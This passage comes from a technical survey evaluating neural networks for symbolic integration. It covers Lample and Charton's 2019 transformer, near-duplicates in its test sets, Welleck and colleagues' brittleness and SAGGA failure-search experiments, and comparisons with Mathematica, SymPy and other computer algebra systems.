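Davis's disguised constant, sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), is easy for a program that simplifies the integrand before integrating. Charton told Davis that the 2019 system did not simplify integrands and could not have solved problems like this. Davis didn't consider this a serious flaw, because a user could run a simplifier first, and a program that turns simple expressions into complicated equivalents could generate training data. He conceded that such problems are artificial, but thought the whole task of integrating complicated random functions was artificial too.

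Mathematica had a similar weakness on the integral that Lample and Charton chose to show off their model:

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x)/√(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1)

The model's first answer, arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²), was correct, while Mathematica and Matlab found no solution. If u = 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x², the numerator is u' and the polynomial under the square root is 1 − u², so the integrand is u'/√(1 − u²), the derivative of arcsin u. Lample and Charton report that Mathematica solved the problem once they rewrote the polynomial as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)².

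Fateman pointed out that a program could find this pattern with a simple rule that integrates the numerator to get u, then compares 1 − u² with the polynomial under the root. Some symbolic programs could already handle the original form. *The Facebook Integral*, by Brent Baccala, demonstrates a solution with Axiom, the system from which FriCAS descends. In Sage, another open-source system, he had to guide the program through the steps of Risch's method. The integrand contains a root, and most systems cover that part of Risch's theory least well. The network recognized a pattern that two leading programs missed, but symbolic methods could also solve the problem.

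The network's success also depends on how a problem is written. Yun found that it could integrate (x + 1)²/((x + 1)⁶ + 1) but failed on the same expression with the powers multiplied out.

Using a simplifier would make the network more dependent on existing software. Davis also objected to this dependence, and concluded that the system depends entirely on symbolic programs that experts had developed over 50 years.

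This is true of differentiation, simplification and checking, but not of integration. A network trained only on backward pairs solved 99.7% of new backward problems with 50 candidate answers per problem, although none of the antiderivatives in its training data came from a symbolic integrator. Lample and Charton suggest adding neural components to mathematical software, which is a more modest proposal than replacing it.

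### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lample and Charton also tested each network on problems from generators that had not supplied its training data. The table gives the percentage solved with 50 candidates.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
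| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained network scored nearly 100% on problems generated the same way as its training data, but it failed on simple integrals such as that of x⁵·sin x, which a student who knew integration by parts would find tedious but not hard.

Lample and Charton blame the opposite length patterns in the forward and backward data, since each network learned only the pattern in its own training set. The scores on by-parts problems support this, because these problems are about as short as forward problems and the forward-trained network did far better on them than the backward-trained one.

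An even simpler explanation for the 17.2% score is problem length. The longest forward problem had 69 tokens, while backward problems averaged 70, so many of them were longer than anything the forward-trained network had processed. Its low score reflects both unfamiliar structure and unfamiliar length, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Training on data from all three generators raised the forward score to 94.3%. Lample and Charton take this as evidence that more varied data solves the problem, and for these test sets it does. But a user's integrals come from none of the three generators, and we can't predict from this experiment how well the network would do on a fourth source. Davis describes one that would be easy to build by adding a typical forward problem to a typical backward one. The antiderivative of the sum is the sum of the two known antiderivatives, but the three generators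 would almost never produce such a problem.

### Near-duplicates in the test sets

Fateman compared the network to a lookup table. Suppose a program multiplies pairs of large primes and stores 100 million products with their factors. It could then "factor" those numbers much faster than Mathematica, but it could not factor any others. If the network's test problems were close copies of its training problems, a high score would likewise prove little.

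To measure the overlap, Piotrowski and colleagues replaced every constant with the same placeholder and checked which test problems still differed from all training problems. They then repeated the check with every minus sign changed to a plus.

| Test set | Problems | New, ignoring constants | New, ignoring constants and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 9,319 | 80% | 75% |
| Forward | 9,986 | 44% | 35% |
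| By parts | 7,777 | 30% | 24% |

By the stricter measure, three quarters of the by-parts problems had a near-duplicate in the training data. Testing on such problems mostly measures whether a network can adjust constants in a familiar solution.

Solving a duplicate of a known problem can still take some mathematics. The functions 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) count as duplicates here, but the first integrates to arctan x and the second to ½·log((x − 1)/(x + 1)). A solver that copied the answer to one would get the other wrong.

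The overlap also can't account for the win over Mathematica, which was on backward problems. With one candidate, the model failed on 1.6% of all backward problems. Even if it solved every near-duplicate, so that all its failures were among the 75% of problems that were new, it would have failed on 2.1% of the new problems and solved about 98%. By the same calculation, it solved at least 82% of new forward problems and at least 87% of new by-parts problems.

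Piotrowski and colleagues also trained a standard translation network on the same data for two hours. It solved 67.7% of backward problems and 64.5% of by-parts problems. If near-duplicates made a test easy, the by-parts score should have been much higher than the backward score.

So Fateman's lookup table is a poor model of the network, at least on problems from its own generators. But the placeholder test detects only one kind of similarity. For example, it counts x²·sin x and x³·sin x as unrelated, although the second is an obvious extension of the first.

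### Solving what SymPy could not

The forward-trained network learned only from integrals that SymPy had solved, so one might expect SymPy's abilities to limit it. On the backward test set, SymPy solved 30% of the problems and the network only 17.2%. But the network solved some that SymPy could not, including these:

| Problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| x²·(tan²x + 1) + 2x·tan x + 1 | x²·tan x + x |
| 1 + 2·cos(2x)/√(sin²(2x) + 1) | x + arcsinh(sin(2x)) |
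| (x·tan x + log(x·cos x) − 1)/log²(x·cos x) | x/log(x·cos x) |

The first problem is a sum of the kind Fateman described. Neither x²·(tan²x + 1) nor 2x·tan x has an elementary antiderivative, so a program that integrates them separately fails. The network writes an answer for the whole expression without splitting it. It could have learned from solvable examples that tan²x + 1 often comes from differentiating tan x, then applied this to problems that SymPy's procedure can't solve.

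This is good evidence that the network did more than reproduce SymPy's results. It doesn't show that the network was a better integrator than SymPy, because the network solved fewer backward problems overall, and Lample and Charton give examples of these successes but don't count them. The problems were also within reach of symbolic programs. A participant in Pasechnik's discussion tried some integrals from the same list in FriCAS and reported no unpleasant surprises.

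*AlphaIntegrator* (2024) describes a later network that selects integration steps and was trained on steps that SymPy produced. This network, too, did clearly better than SymPy, which solved 83.3% of the 10,000 new problems used in the test.

### What a fair test would need

Which program solves the most problems can depend on the functions in the test, even if every problem was created by differentiation. The table gives the percentages of problems that SymPy and Mathematica solved in the first pass of Desmond's experiment, which used much shorter integrands than Lample and Charton did.

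| Functions besides arithmetic and powers | Problems | SymPy | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,993 | 92.4 | 82.3 |
| Square roots and exponentials | 117,674 | 93.0 | 99.2 |
| Square roots, exponentials and logarithms | 49,538 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Sine and cosine | 51,027 | 80.8 | 98.7 |

SymPy leads by 10 points in the first row and trails by 18 in the last. A single overall score would depend mostly on how many problems of each kind the test contained, so a fair test should report a separate score for each kind.

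The test problems should also come from sources that were not used to train the network or develop its competitors. Shafiq and colleagues note that symbolic integration still has no agreed benchmark, and they suggest Rubi's large problem collection and Maple's test suite as independent data for checking networks. Both are independent of Lample and Charton's generators, but Rubi's developers built their rules alongside their problem collection, and Maplesoft uses its suite to test Maple. A comparison should therefore use both and remove any near-duplicates of the network's training problems.

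Some of the problems should contain unspecified constants, and some should have no elementary antiderivative. The scoring should accept correct answers that use special functions. It should also count wrong answers separately from missing ones, because Davis argues that a wrong answer is worse than none.

All the solvers' answers should be checked by the same verifier, and the solvers should have similar resources. In 2019, SymPy could check 50 candidates from Lample and Charton's model, while Mathematica got one call to one command. Desmond gave the symbolic programs several strategies each, which is closer to the multiple attempts a network gets from a wide beam. Computing time is harder to equalize because the hardware differs. Lample and Charton's model usually took less than a second per problem, but Yun needed about two seconds on an ordinary processor with more than ten threads running.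 FriCAS averaged about 7 milliseconds on the forward set.

The test's designer should also state which values the variable can take. In the first pass, Desmond had Mathematica assume that x and all unspecified constants were positive, which lets it replace √(x²) with x. Without that assumption, a program may fail to simplify an integrand that the designer considers easy.

Finally, a useful report would record more than whether each answer was correct. Abbasi's (2018) independent comparison of computer algebra systems lists the running time for each integral, a letter grade for the answer and whether an antiderivative is known. Results for individual problems would also show which ones only the network solved, which would be more informative than its total score to someone who already owns Mathematica.

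## Testing whether the network follows the rules of integration

Anyone who can integrate 26x⁴² can also integrate 88x⁴², because the same rule applies to both: raise the power by one and divide by the new power. A score on randomly generated problems can't show whether a network has learned such a rule or only many separate cases. A network that lacks the rule could solve a problem but fail when a constant changes, even though Piotrowski and colleagues treated problems that differ only in constants and signs as near-duplicates.

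Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested this directly by giving new problems to the network that Lample and Charton had released. That network had been trained on forward, backward and by-parts data together. Allowed ten candidate answers per problem, it solves 95.6% of forward test problems, 99.5% of backward ones and 99.6% of those made with integration by parts.

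### Measuring failures

The study's main measure is the failure rate at k candidates, or Fail@k, the counterpart of Lample and Charton's accuracy at a given beam width:

Fail@k = (problems with no correct answer among the first k candidates) / (all problems)

Fail@1 depends only on the top answer, while Fail@10 is the failure rate for a user who checks ten.

The test for one type of function takes five steps, and Welleck and colleagues published code for repeating it:

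1. Download Lample and Charton's code and their network trained on all three kinds of data.
2. Pick a template, such as a·cos(bx), and draw 1,000 different pairs of whole numbers a and b from 1 to 100.
3. Run a beam search of width 10 on each problem, or width 50 to measure Fail@50.
4. Use SymPy to differentiate each candidate and subtract the integrand. The candidate is correct if the result simplifies to 0.
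5. Count the problems with no correct answer among the first 1, 10 or 50 candidates.

Checking answers with SymPy can make the failure rates too low or too high. When SymPy ran out of time on a candidate, the researchers generally counted the problem as solved, which lowers the rates. SymPy can also fail to confirm a correct answer, which raises them. To limit these false failures, the researchers left out hyperbolic functions, which SymPy simplifies poorly.

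### Changing only the coefficients

The first test used seven simple functions, with coefficients a and b from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of problems the network failed to solve.

| Function | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a·log(bx) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a·x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| a·e^(bx) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| a·sin(bx) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
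| a·cos(bx) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| a·tan(bx) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

For 26x⁴², the model's top answer was (26/43)·x⁴³, which is correct. Its top answers were wrong for 88x⁴², where it gave 8x⁴³, and for 53x⁴², where it gave (x⁴⁴ + x)/x, which equals x⁴³ + 1 and has the derivative 43x⁴². The row for a·x⁴² is probably based on fewer problems than most of the other rows, because it has only one coefficient to vary. Its percentages match 45 and 6 failures out of 99 problems.

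These functions are far simpler than the integrals on which the model beat Mathematica. Yet with ten candidate answers, it failed on about a fifth of the exponentials, sines and cosines, compared with 4.4% of forward test problems and 0.5% of backward ones.

Welleck and colleagues attribute the pattern to division. The antiderivative of a·log(bx) is a·x·(log(bx) − 1), so the network only has to copy a and b into the right places. Integrating a·x only requires halving a. The antiderivative of a·cos(bx) is (a/b)·sin(bx), so the network has to divide a by b.

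Their examples don't fit this explanation neatly. The model correctly reduced 30/39 to give (10/13)·sin(39x) for 30·cos(39x). But it gave the wrong answer (1/17)·sin(83x) for 17·cos(83x), where 17/83 doesn't reduce and copying the two numbers would have been enough. Copying would also have been enough for almost every a·x⁴², since a/43 reduces only when a is 43 or 86. Division could still be part of the problem. The training answers presumably had fractions in lowest terms, so the network may have to determine whether a fraction reduces before writing the first digit.

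Another possible cause is that some numbers were rare in training. The researchers regard the range from 1 to 100 as covered because it contained 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample of 200,000 training sequences. But within that range, 83 was probably much rarer than 2, because the generator drew integers from −5 to 5 and larger ones came only from calculations with these.

*AlphaIntegrator* provides some evidence that arithmetic is the weak point. Its network chooses integration steps and leaves the calculations to a symbolic program. The paper reports failure rates of 0.4% for a·x⁴², 0.2% for sines and 0.0% for cosines with a beam width of 5. The comparison favours the newer system, because it was tested on coefficients only up to 50, while the figures quoted for the 2019 model come from the test with coefficients up to 100. The newer system also failed on 14.1% of tangents, not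 much better than the older one, so arithmetic can't explain all the failures.

Welleck and colleagues also made small changes to problems the model had solved from the validation set, which resembles the training data. Multiplying the integrand by a whole number from 1 to 100 made the model's top answer wrong 16.3% of the time, and dividing it by such a number did so 13.7% of the time. Adding a term caused errors less often, 3.3% of the time for e^x and 5.3% for log x.

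The two lower rates provide little evidence of brittleness. Lample and Charton's network trained on all three kinds of data gave a wrong first answer on 1.9% of new backward problems and 10.9% of new forward ones. When problems are selected because a network solved them, their initial failure rate is zero only because of that selection, so some failures would appear after any change.

### Solved parts, unsolved sums

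The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. A solver that follows this rule and can integrate two functions can therefore integrate their sum. The 2019 model often couldn't:

| Problem | Model's top answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| x²⁰⁹ | x²¹⁰/210 | Yes |
| x⁷⁶⁴ | x⁷⁶⁵/765 | Yes |
| x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ | x²⁰⁵/205 | No |
| 14·cos(58x) | (7/29)·sin(58x) | Yes |
| 46·cos(84x) | (23/42)·sin(84x) | Yes |
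| 14·cos(58x) + 46·cos(84x) | sin(59x)·cos x | No |

To measure how common this is, Welleck and colleagues collected problems that the model had solved and added them together in random groups of two, three or four. They used three collections:

- powers x^c and x^(1/c), with c up to 1,000
- simple functions from the coefficient test
- validation problems of at most 20 tokens, so that the sums stayed within the lengths seen in training

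The table gives failure rates for 1,000 sums of each kind.

| Terms in the sum | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 powers | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| 3 powers | 99.5 | 97.5 | 91.3 |
| 4 powers | 99.8 | 97.4 | 86.2 |
| 2 coefficient problems | 29.2 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 coefficient problems | 61.0 | 37.5 | 23.8 |
| 4 coefficient problems | 60.0 | 38.7 | 23.1 |
| 2 validation problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
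| 3 validation problems | 43.6 | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 validation problems | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |

The model solved every one of these terms on its own, so none of the failures comes from a term it couldn't integrate.

The 84.9% failure rate for sums of two powers is the most striking number in the study, but it reflects both the difficulty of adding terms and the difficulty of handling rare numbers. Most of the exponents are above 100, and fewer than 1% of the positive integers in the training sample were that large. The network can handle one such number at a time, as x⁷⁶⁴ shows, but a sum requires it to handle two without mixing them up. Its answer for x^(1/3) + x^(1/606) correctly had two separate power terms, but the numbers in both were wrong. The coefficient problems use integers that were common in training, so their 29.2% failure rate is a better estimate of how often adding two terms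 causes errors by itself.

The network can integrate some sums. Its training data contained many of them, and it rarely failed when e^x was added to a problem it had already solved. But its failure rate depends heavily on which terms are added, even though the sum rule applies to any terms.

The network also fails on longer sums more often than the number of terms alone would suggest. If it failed independently on each term in a sum of validation problems, a 15.0% failure rate for two terms would imply about 22% for three and 28% for four. The actual rates were 43.6% and 79.2%. Each term is apparently harder to integrate when there are others, perhaps because the answer is longer.

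A short program could avoid all these failures by splitting each sum and giving the network one term at a time. That works here because every term has a known elementary antiderivative. It would fail on the sums Fateman described, in which only the whole sum has an elementary antiderivative, so the program would also have to give the network the whole sum.

### Larger formulas and larger numbers

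The training formulas had at most 15 operators. Welleck and colleagues ran the same generator with higher limits and measured how failures increased:

| Operators | Fail@1 | Fail@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 37.1 | 24.4 |
| 35 | 59.2 | 49.0 |

The network can solve problems larger than any it trained on. When allowed ten candidate answers per problem, it solved 98% of problems with 20 operators and about half of those with 35, which is more than twice the training limit.

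The model had more trouble with larger integers. In the training sample, 0.2% of the positive integers were between 100 and 200, 0.096% between 1,000 and 2,000, and 0.005% between 10,000 and 20,000. The model still did well on a·x and a·log(bx) as the coefficients grew. Failure rates for exponentials, sines, cosines and tangents were 17% to 21% with ten candidates and coefficients up to 100, but rose to nearly 100% for large coefficients.

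For a person, a·cos(bx) is no harder to integrate when a and b have four digits, because the answer is still (a/b)·sin(bx). The network's results on logarithms show that it can copy large numbers, so the length of the numbers alone can't explain its failures.

### An automatic search for failures

Hand-written templates reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for. Welleck and colleagues therefore built SAGGA (Symbolic Archive Generation with Genetic Algorithms), a program that searches for problems the network gets wrong. A genetic algorithm randomly changes a set of candidates, keeps those that score best, and repeats the process with them.

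By default, SAGGA starts from 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1. It makes about 1,000 altered problems per round by changing parts of their trees, for example by replacing a number, swapping an operator or adding a term. Each problem scores 0 if the network's top answer is correct and 1 divided by the problem's length if it is wrong, so short failures score highest. SAGGA stores the failures, sorts problems into ten clusters by similarity, and uses the highest-scoring problems from each cluster as starting points for the next round. Without the clusters, the search could fill up with variations on a single failure.

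A round takes about four minutes on one graphics card, and three rounds were enough to collect 1,000 failures. In a more limited search, SAGGA could only replace numbers in a few simple formulas with integers from −100 to 100. Some of the failures it found there involved no calculus beyond the first rule a student learns, that the integral of a constant k is kx:

| Problem | Model's answer as written | Simplified |
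|---|---|---|
| −33 | x² + x − (x + 16)² | −31x − 256 |
| −104 | x² + 2x − (x + 25)² | −48x − 625 |
| −136 | x² − x·(x + 130) + 2x | −128x |

The integral of −136 is −136x. The model instead wrote a formula in which x² cancels, leaving −130x + 2x, or −128x. The formula would have been correct with 138 in place of 130. The model answered −103x for −103, so it can use the simple form.

Welleck and colleagues suggest that the network has difficulty following the rule because its written answers are so much longer than their simplified forms. This doesn't explain why the answers are long, but backward generation might. If the generator produced x² + x − (x + 16)² and did not expand the square, the derivative would still simplify to −31, giving a training pair with −31 as the problem and the unexpanded formula as the answer. A network trained on such pairs would have to choose numbers that combine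 to the right total. The researchers don't report looking for these pairs in the training data.

Another failure shows how an answer's form can create unnecessary arithmetic. The model correctly integrated 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22. Its answer to the second simplifies to 2x·(x⁴² + 469)/43, where 469 should be 473, or 11 × 43. The integral of 22 is 22x, which only requires copying the 22, but putting both terms over the common denominator 43 requires a multiplication.

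SAGGA's collections are useful as a source of examples, but they can't be used to measure how often the network fails on solvable problems, because SAGGA doesn't check whether an elementary antiderivative exists. In one search, SAGGA looked for failures similar to validation problems that the network had solved. It found three near −x² + x + log 4·tan x, with tan(17x²), tan(2x²) and tan(63/x²) in place of tan x. None has an elementary antiderivative, so the network's failures on them aren't evidence about its robustness. The same is true of −100·x^x and 169·sin(4x)/x, which SAGGA found in a wider search. The researchers count such problems separately, as "exploits" of gaps in the training data.

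Others from the wider search are real failures. The model integrated 30^x correctly, but for 119^x, whose antiderivative is 119^x/log 119, it answered 119^(x−1).

### Search errors and model errors

A wrong answer can come from a search error or a model error. In a search error, the network gives a correct answer the highest probability, but beam search drops its first tokens and never finds it. In a model error, the network gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct ones. A better search would fix only search errors.

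Welleck and colleagues separated the two by running a beam search of width 500 on the simple functions. For exponentials with no correct answer among the 500 candidates, the top candidate had an average probability of about 94%. All 500 together had 99.4%, leaving at most 0.6% for all other answers, including every correct one. A better search could therefore find only answers to which the network assigns very low probability. Only about 3% of the exponentials still failed with 500 candidates, but even when the list included a correct answer, it was often near the bottom, where probabilities were a few in a million.

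Random sampling did worse than beam search. When the researchers drew 500 answers according to the network's probabilities, they got only 14 different ones.

For the second test, they took validation problems from the forward generator that the model had failed. They compared the probability of the recorded answer with those of the candidates:

- In 91.6% of first-candidate failures, the recorded answer was less probable than the wrong answer at the top, so even a perfect search would not have put it first.
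- In 65.2% of ten-candidate failures, the recorded answer was less probable than the last of the ten.

The researchers conclude that most failures would remain even with a perfect search. However, the test checks only the recorded answer, and an antiderivative can have many correct forms. A perfect search might find another correct form with a higher probability, so 91.6% is an upper limit on the share of failures that would remain. Even going by the second figure, a better search might fix more than a third of the ten-candidate failures. Model errors are clearly common, but the study doesn't show that search has little effect.

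### Longer candidate lists and their cost

Checking 500 candidates nearly eliminated the coefficient failures. The failure rate fell from about 30% to 3% for exponentials, and was 0.1% for cosines and 3.7% for tangents. The network can usually produce the right answer to these problems, even when it ranks a wrong one first.

Longer lists helped much less with sums of powers. Welleck and colleagues timed SymPy on all 3,000 sums, allowing one second per candidate and stopping at the first correct answer. The numbers solved can be calculated from the failure rates above.

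| Candidates per problem | Sums solved | Checking time | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 327 | 28 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 50 | 517 | 2.3 hours | 41.7 hours |

With 50 candidate answers instead of one, the network solves about three times as many sums, but checking takes about 25 times as long and the network still fails on 83% of the sums. The researchers write that 50 candidates do not bring the failure rate on these sums below 90%, but their table gives failure rates of 70.8% for sums of two powers and 86.2% for sums of four.

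The gain may be smaller than it looks, because a problem counts as solved if SymPy runs out of time checking a candidate, and each extra candidate is another chance for that to happen. With 50 candidates, SymPy ran out of time so often on sums of validation problems that the researchers did not count timeouts as correct for those results.

Testing each candidate at a few points before using SymPy would reduce the computation and make lists of 500 more practical for short problems, but it wouldn't help when the list contains no correct answer.

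### One network and the method behind it

These tests show that the 2019 model does not reliably apply the constant rule, the sum rule or the rule for powers. Its test score could hide these failures because the test set contains few problems of any one type. A network can fail on a third of all functions of the form a·cos(bx) and its score will barely drop.

Researchers disagree about how much further the conclusion extends. Barket and colleagues summarize the study as concluding that current deep learning approaches lack the structured reasoning that symbolic mathematics needs. Welleck and colleagues describe their own explanations as "speculations". They suspect that the training data covers each type of problem too thinly, so many procedures fit it, and that ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest one. They list possible remedies, including different training data,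 a different architecture and a different learning method, but tried none of them. Every result comes from a single trained network, and the tests record only its answers, so finding the procedure that produces them requires looking inside a network.

*Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) shows how much the training data can matter in a related task. A transformer learned to estimate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space, and an estimate within 2% counted as correct. After training on matrices with entries spread evenly between −10 and 10, the transformer did almost perfectly on similar matrices. When the test entries were spread just 10% more widely, its accuracy fell to 26%. The paper cites Welleck and colleagues' results as an earlier example of this failure to generalize. But after training on matrices whose eigenvalues had a different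 distribution, with more extreme values, the transformer was about 95% accurate on all the test sets, including matrices of the original kind.

The narrowness in the eigenvalue task came largely from the choice of examples, and the same could be true of integration. An important difference is that an eigenvalue can be off by 1% and still count as correct, while an antiderivative with 469 in place of 473 is wrong.

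Later perturbation tests on language models also suggest that some systems are more brittle than others. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) found that small changes to symbolic problems sharply lowered most models' scores but affected the best models much less. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports average losses of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on disguised competition problems. A more direct test would be to retrain Lample and Charton's network with coefficients spread evenly up to 1,000 and with sums of unrelated terms, then rerun Welleck and colleagues' published code on it.

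## How a network's errors differ from a symbolic solver's

The function 169·sin(4x)/x has no elementary antiderivative. Mathematica returns 169·Si(4x), where Si is the sine integral, a special function. A symbolic program without special functions returns the integral unevaluated. The 2019 model always outputs something and can write only elementary formulas, so any answer it gives here is wrong.

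### Missing answers and unwieldy ones

The largest independent record of how symbolic programs fail is Nasser Abbasi's. Abbasi (2025), in *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*, lists the editions of a test that has grown from 28,425 integrals in 2018 to more than 100,000 in 2024. The *email release notes summer 2023* (2023) give results for each system on 85,963 integrals:

| System | Solved (%) | Graded A (%) | Average answer size |
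|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 98.2 | 75.3 | 311 |
| Rubi | 94.2 | 87.4 | 154 |
| Maple | 86.6 | 60.5 | 64,603 |
| FriCAS | 80.9 | 50.0 | 1,162 |
| Giac | 59.0 | 38.6 | 633 |
| Maxima | 57.3 | 39.7 | 587 |
| Matlab | 57.1 | – | 665 |
| SymPy | 43.6 | 25.9 | 373 |

Size is roughly the number of symbols in the answer. An answer gets an A if it is at most twice as large as the best known one and contains no special functions or imaginary numbers that the best one avoids. Rubi's scores overstate its ability, since much of the collection comes from its own test suite. Maple's average size is inflated because it doesn't simplify its answers by default.

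Mathematica's usual fault on this collection is a clumsy answer. It gave an answer that fell short of an A on 23% of the problems, and no acceptable answer on another 1.8%. In an example from Shalyt and colleagues, Mathematica returned e^(½(log x − 2·log 2)) instead of the equivalent ½√x. Giac's longest answer in Abbasi's test, for cos³(bx + a)·sin²(bx + a)/(dx + c)⁴, was more than five million characters long. Norman and Jeffrey write in *Software for indefinite integration* that systems also sometimes use elliptic integrals or imaginary numbers when something more elementary would do.

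When a symbolic program gives no answer, how it stops can be informative. FriCAS stopped with an error on 2,017 of the integrals, about an eighth of its failures, and several of its error messages include the words "implementation incomplete". Maxima stopped 4,742 times because it needed more information, such as whether a constant is positive. It could presumably have solved some of those problems if a user had been there to reply, but Abbasi's script could not. A timeout is much less informative. Abbasi therefore counts an unevaluated integral as a success if no closed form exists, but counts a timeout on the same problem as a failure.

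*Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (October 2025) has the newest figures for differential equations. With three minutes per equation, Maple solved 96.1% of 25,416 textbook equations, Mathematica 94.9% and SymPy 70.6%. Mathematica had solved only 61.6% of Lample and Charton's second-order equations. Textbook equations are the kind its methods were written for, and the version tested on them was six years newer.

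### Scoring a wrong answer against no answer

Davis proposed a thought experiment in which a test consists of random, enormously complex integrands. Few would have elementary antiderivatives, so the 2019 model would answer nearly all of them wrongly. Mathematica would fail on them too, but presumably by giving up or running out of time. If a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would easily do better.

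In a hypothetical test of 1,000 random integrands, 50 have elementary antiderivatives. The symbolic program finds 40 of these and returns nothing for the other 960 integrands, though it can prove that 600 of them have no elementary antiderivative. The network finds 45 and gives wrong answers for the other 955. A perfect verifier would reject the wrong answers, leaving those integrands unanswered.

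| Scoring rule | Symbolic program | Network | Network with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per correct antiderivative | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Also −1 per wrong answer | 40 | −910 | 45 |
| Also +1 per proof that none exists | 640 | −910 | 45 |

The network alone leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is almost zero. With a penalty of w points per wrong answer, its score is 45 − 955w, which falls below 40 once w exceeds about 0.005. With a verifier, the network leads again under the second rule. It is far behind under the third, because rejecting candidates, however many, does not prove that no solution exists.

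Davis doubted that checking would be so simple. If someone makes a small change to a backward-generated problem, the new function almost certainly has no elementary antiderivative, and checking the network's answer then means comparing two very complicated expressions, which takes a powerful simplifier. But it is mostly correct answers that are hard to confirm, since a clear difference between the expressions at one input value is enough to reject a wrong answer. With a weak simplifier, the network would therefore lose some of its 45 points, but few wrong answers would be accepted. Losing five points would leave it level with the symbolic program.

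A verifier helps much less when wrong answers are rare. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system in which a language model splits a problem into parts and solves them, and a SymPy verifier checks the results. In three runs on 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the language model alone solved all 20 every time. Splitting the problems introduced errors, and the model alone made none for the verifier to catch. The paper suggests that the verifier is useful because it reports errors, and gives an example in which it caught a wrong discriminant (16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4) and the model then corrected it. The paper acknowledges that this is only an illustration. The test also can't show an improvement in accuracy, because the model alone already scores 100%.

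The 2019 comparison used the first scoring rule. Shafiq and colleagues fairly criticize it for counting timeouts and wrong answers together. They also say that wrong answers should come only from the transformer, but symbolic programs sometimes return them too.

### Near misses

Before Lample and Charton's paper, Piotrowski and colleagues had trained a small LSTM network on a simpler task, rewriting polynomials in a standard form. For example, x·(x + 1) + 1 becomes x² + x + 1. They made six datasets, most with 300,000 examples, and the polynomials averaged about 25 symbols. The network solved 99.2% of test problems that had one variable, the constants 0 and 1, and only addition and multiplication. It solved 71.8% of those that had three variables, the constants 0 to 2, and powers.

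Between 97% and 99% of the network's wrong outputs were still valid polynomials. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 64% of the wrong outputs were wrong only in their constants, which were usually too small. For example, the network might give 2x² + 4x + 2 for (x + 2)·(2x + 1), which equals 2x² + 5x + 2. This may be because large constants were rarer in the training data, though the researchers didn't test that.

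Near misses were common, but on every dataset at least 36% of the wrong outputs were wrong in some other way. The 2019 model made both kinds of error when integrating. It wrote 469 where 473 belongs, which is a near miss, but it also gave sin(59x)·cos x as the integral of 14·cos(58x) + 46·cos(84x).

Shafiq and colleagues describe a stronger result by Charton for transformers that work on matrices. The network gave the right matrix 92% of the time, but in 99% of cases its matrix had eigenvalues within 1% of the correct ones. If every right matrix is among that 99%, about seven eighths of the wrong matrices still had nearly the right eigenvalues. Charton's result led to the conjecture that mathematical transformers don't produce absurd answers. The sum of cosines above is a reason to doubt that the conjecture holds for integration.

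A near miss can be easy to repair, because the check that rejects it also shows what is wrong. Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, use the integral of x⁷·cos(x⁴) as an example, with the wrong answer ¼x⁴·sin(x⁴). Its derivative is

x⁷·cos(x⁴) + x³·sin(x⁴)

The derivative of the wrong answer, ¼x⁴·sin(x⁴), is x⁷·cos(x⁴) + x³·sin(x⁴), but the original integrand is only the first term. The extra term integrates to −¼cos(x⁴), and subtracting that from the wrong answer gives the correct one, ¼x⁴·sin(x⁴) + ¼cos(x⁴). In general, the correction is itself an integral, so this helps only when the leftover is easier to integrate than the original problem, and for a bad enough answer it will be harder.

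Their system sends a failed answer back to a language model for another attempt. In another of their examples, the integral of x²·log(1 + x) from 0 to 1, the rejected answer is ⅓log 2 − 5/9 and the corrected one is ⅔log 2 − 5/18. The rejected answer looks plausible because, like the corrected one, it is a multiple of log 2 minus a fraction. But its value is about −0.32, and the integral can't be negative because the integrand is never negative between 0 and 1.

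### When symbolic programs are wrong

Symbolic programs can make mistakes when they rewrite an integrand. For example, a program that replaces √(x²) with x gets the integral x²/2, whose derivative has the wrong sign for negative x. The correct answer is ½x·√(x²). *Introduction to the Symbolic Integration System* (2013), which describes Mathematica's integrator, explains that the program tries to restore lost signs, which isn't always straightforward and often makes the answer much longer. Some of the clumsiness recorded in Abbasi's grades may therefore come from keeping answers correct everywhere.

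Another kind of error survives differentiation. The standard substitution t = tan(x/2) gives this antiderivative for 1/(2 + cos x):

(2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3)

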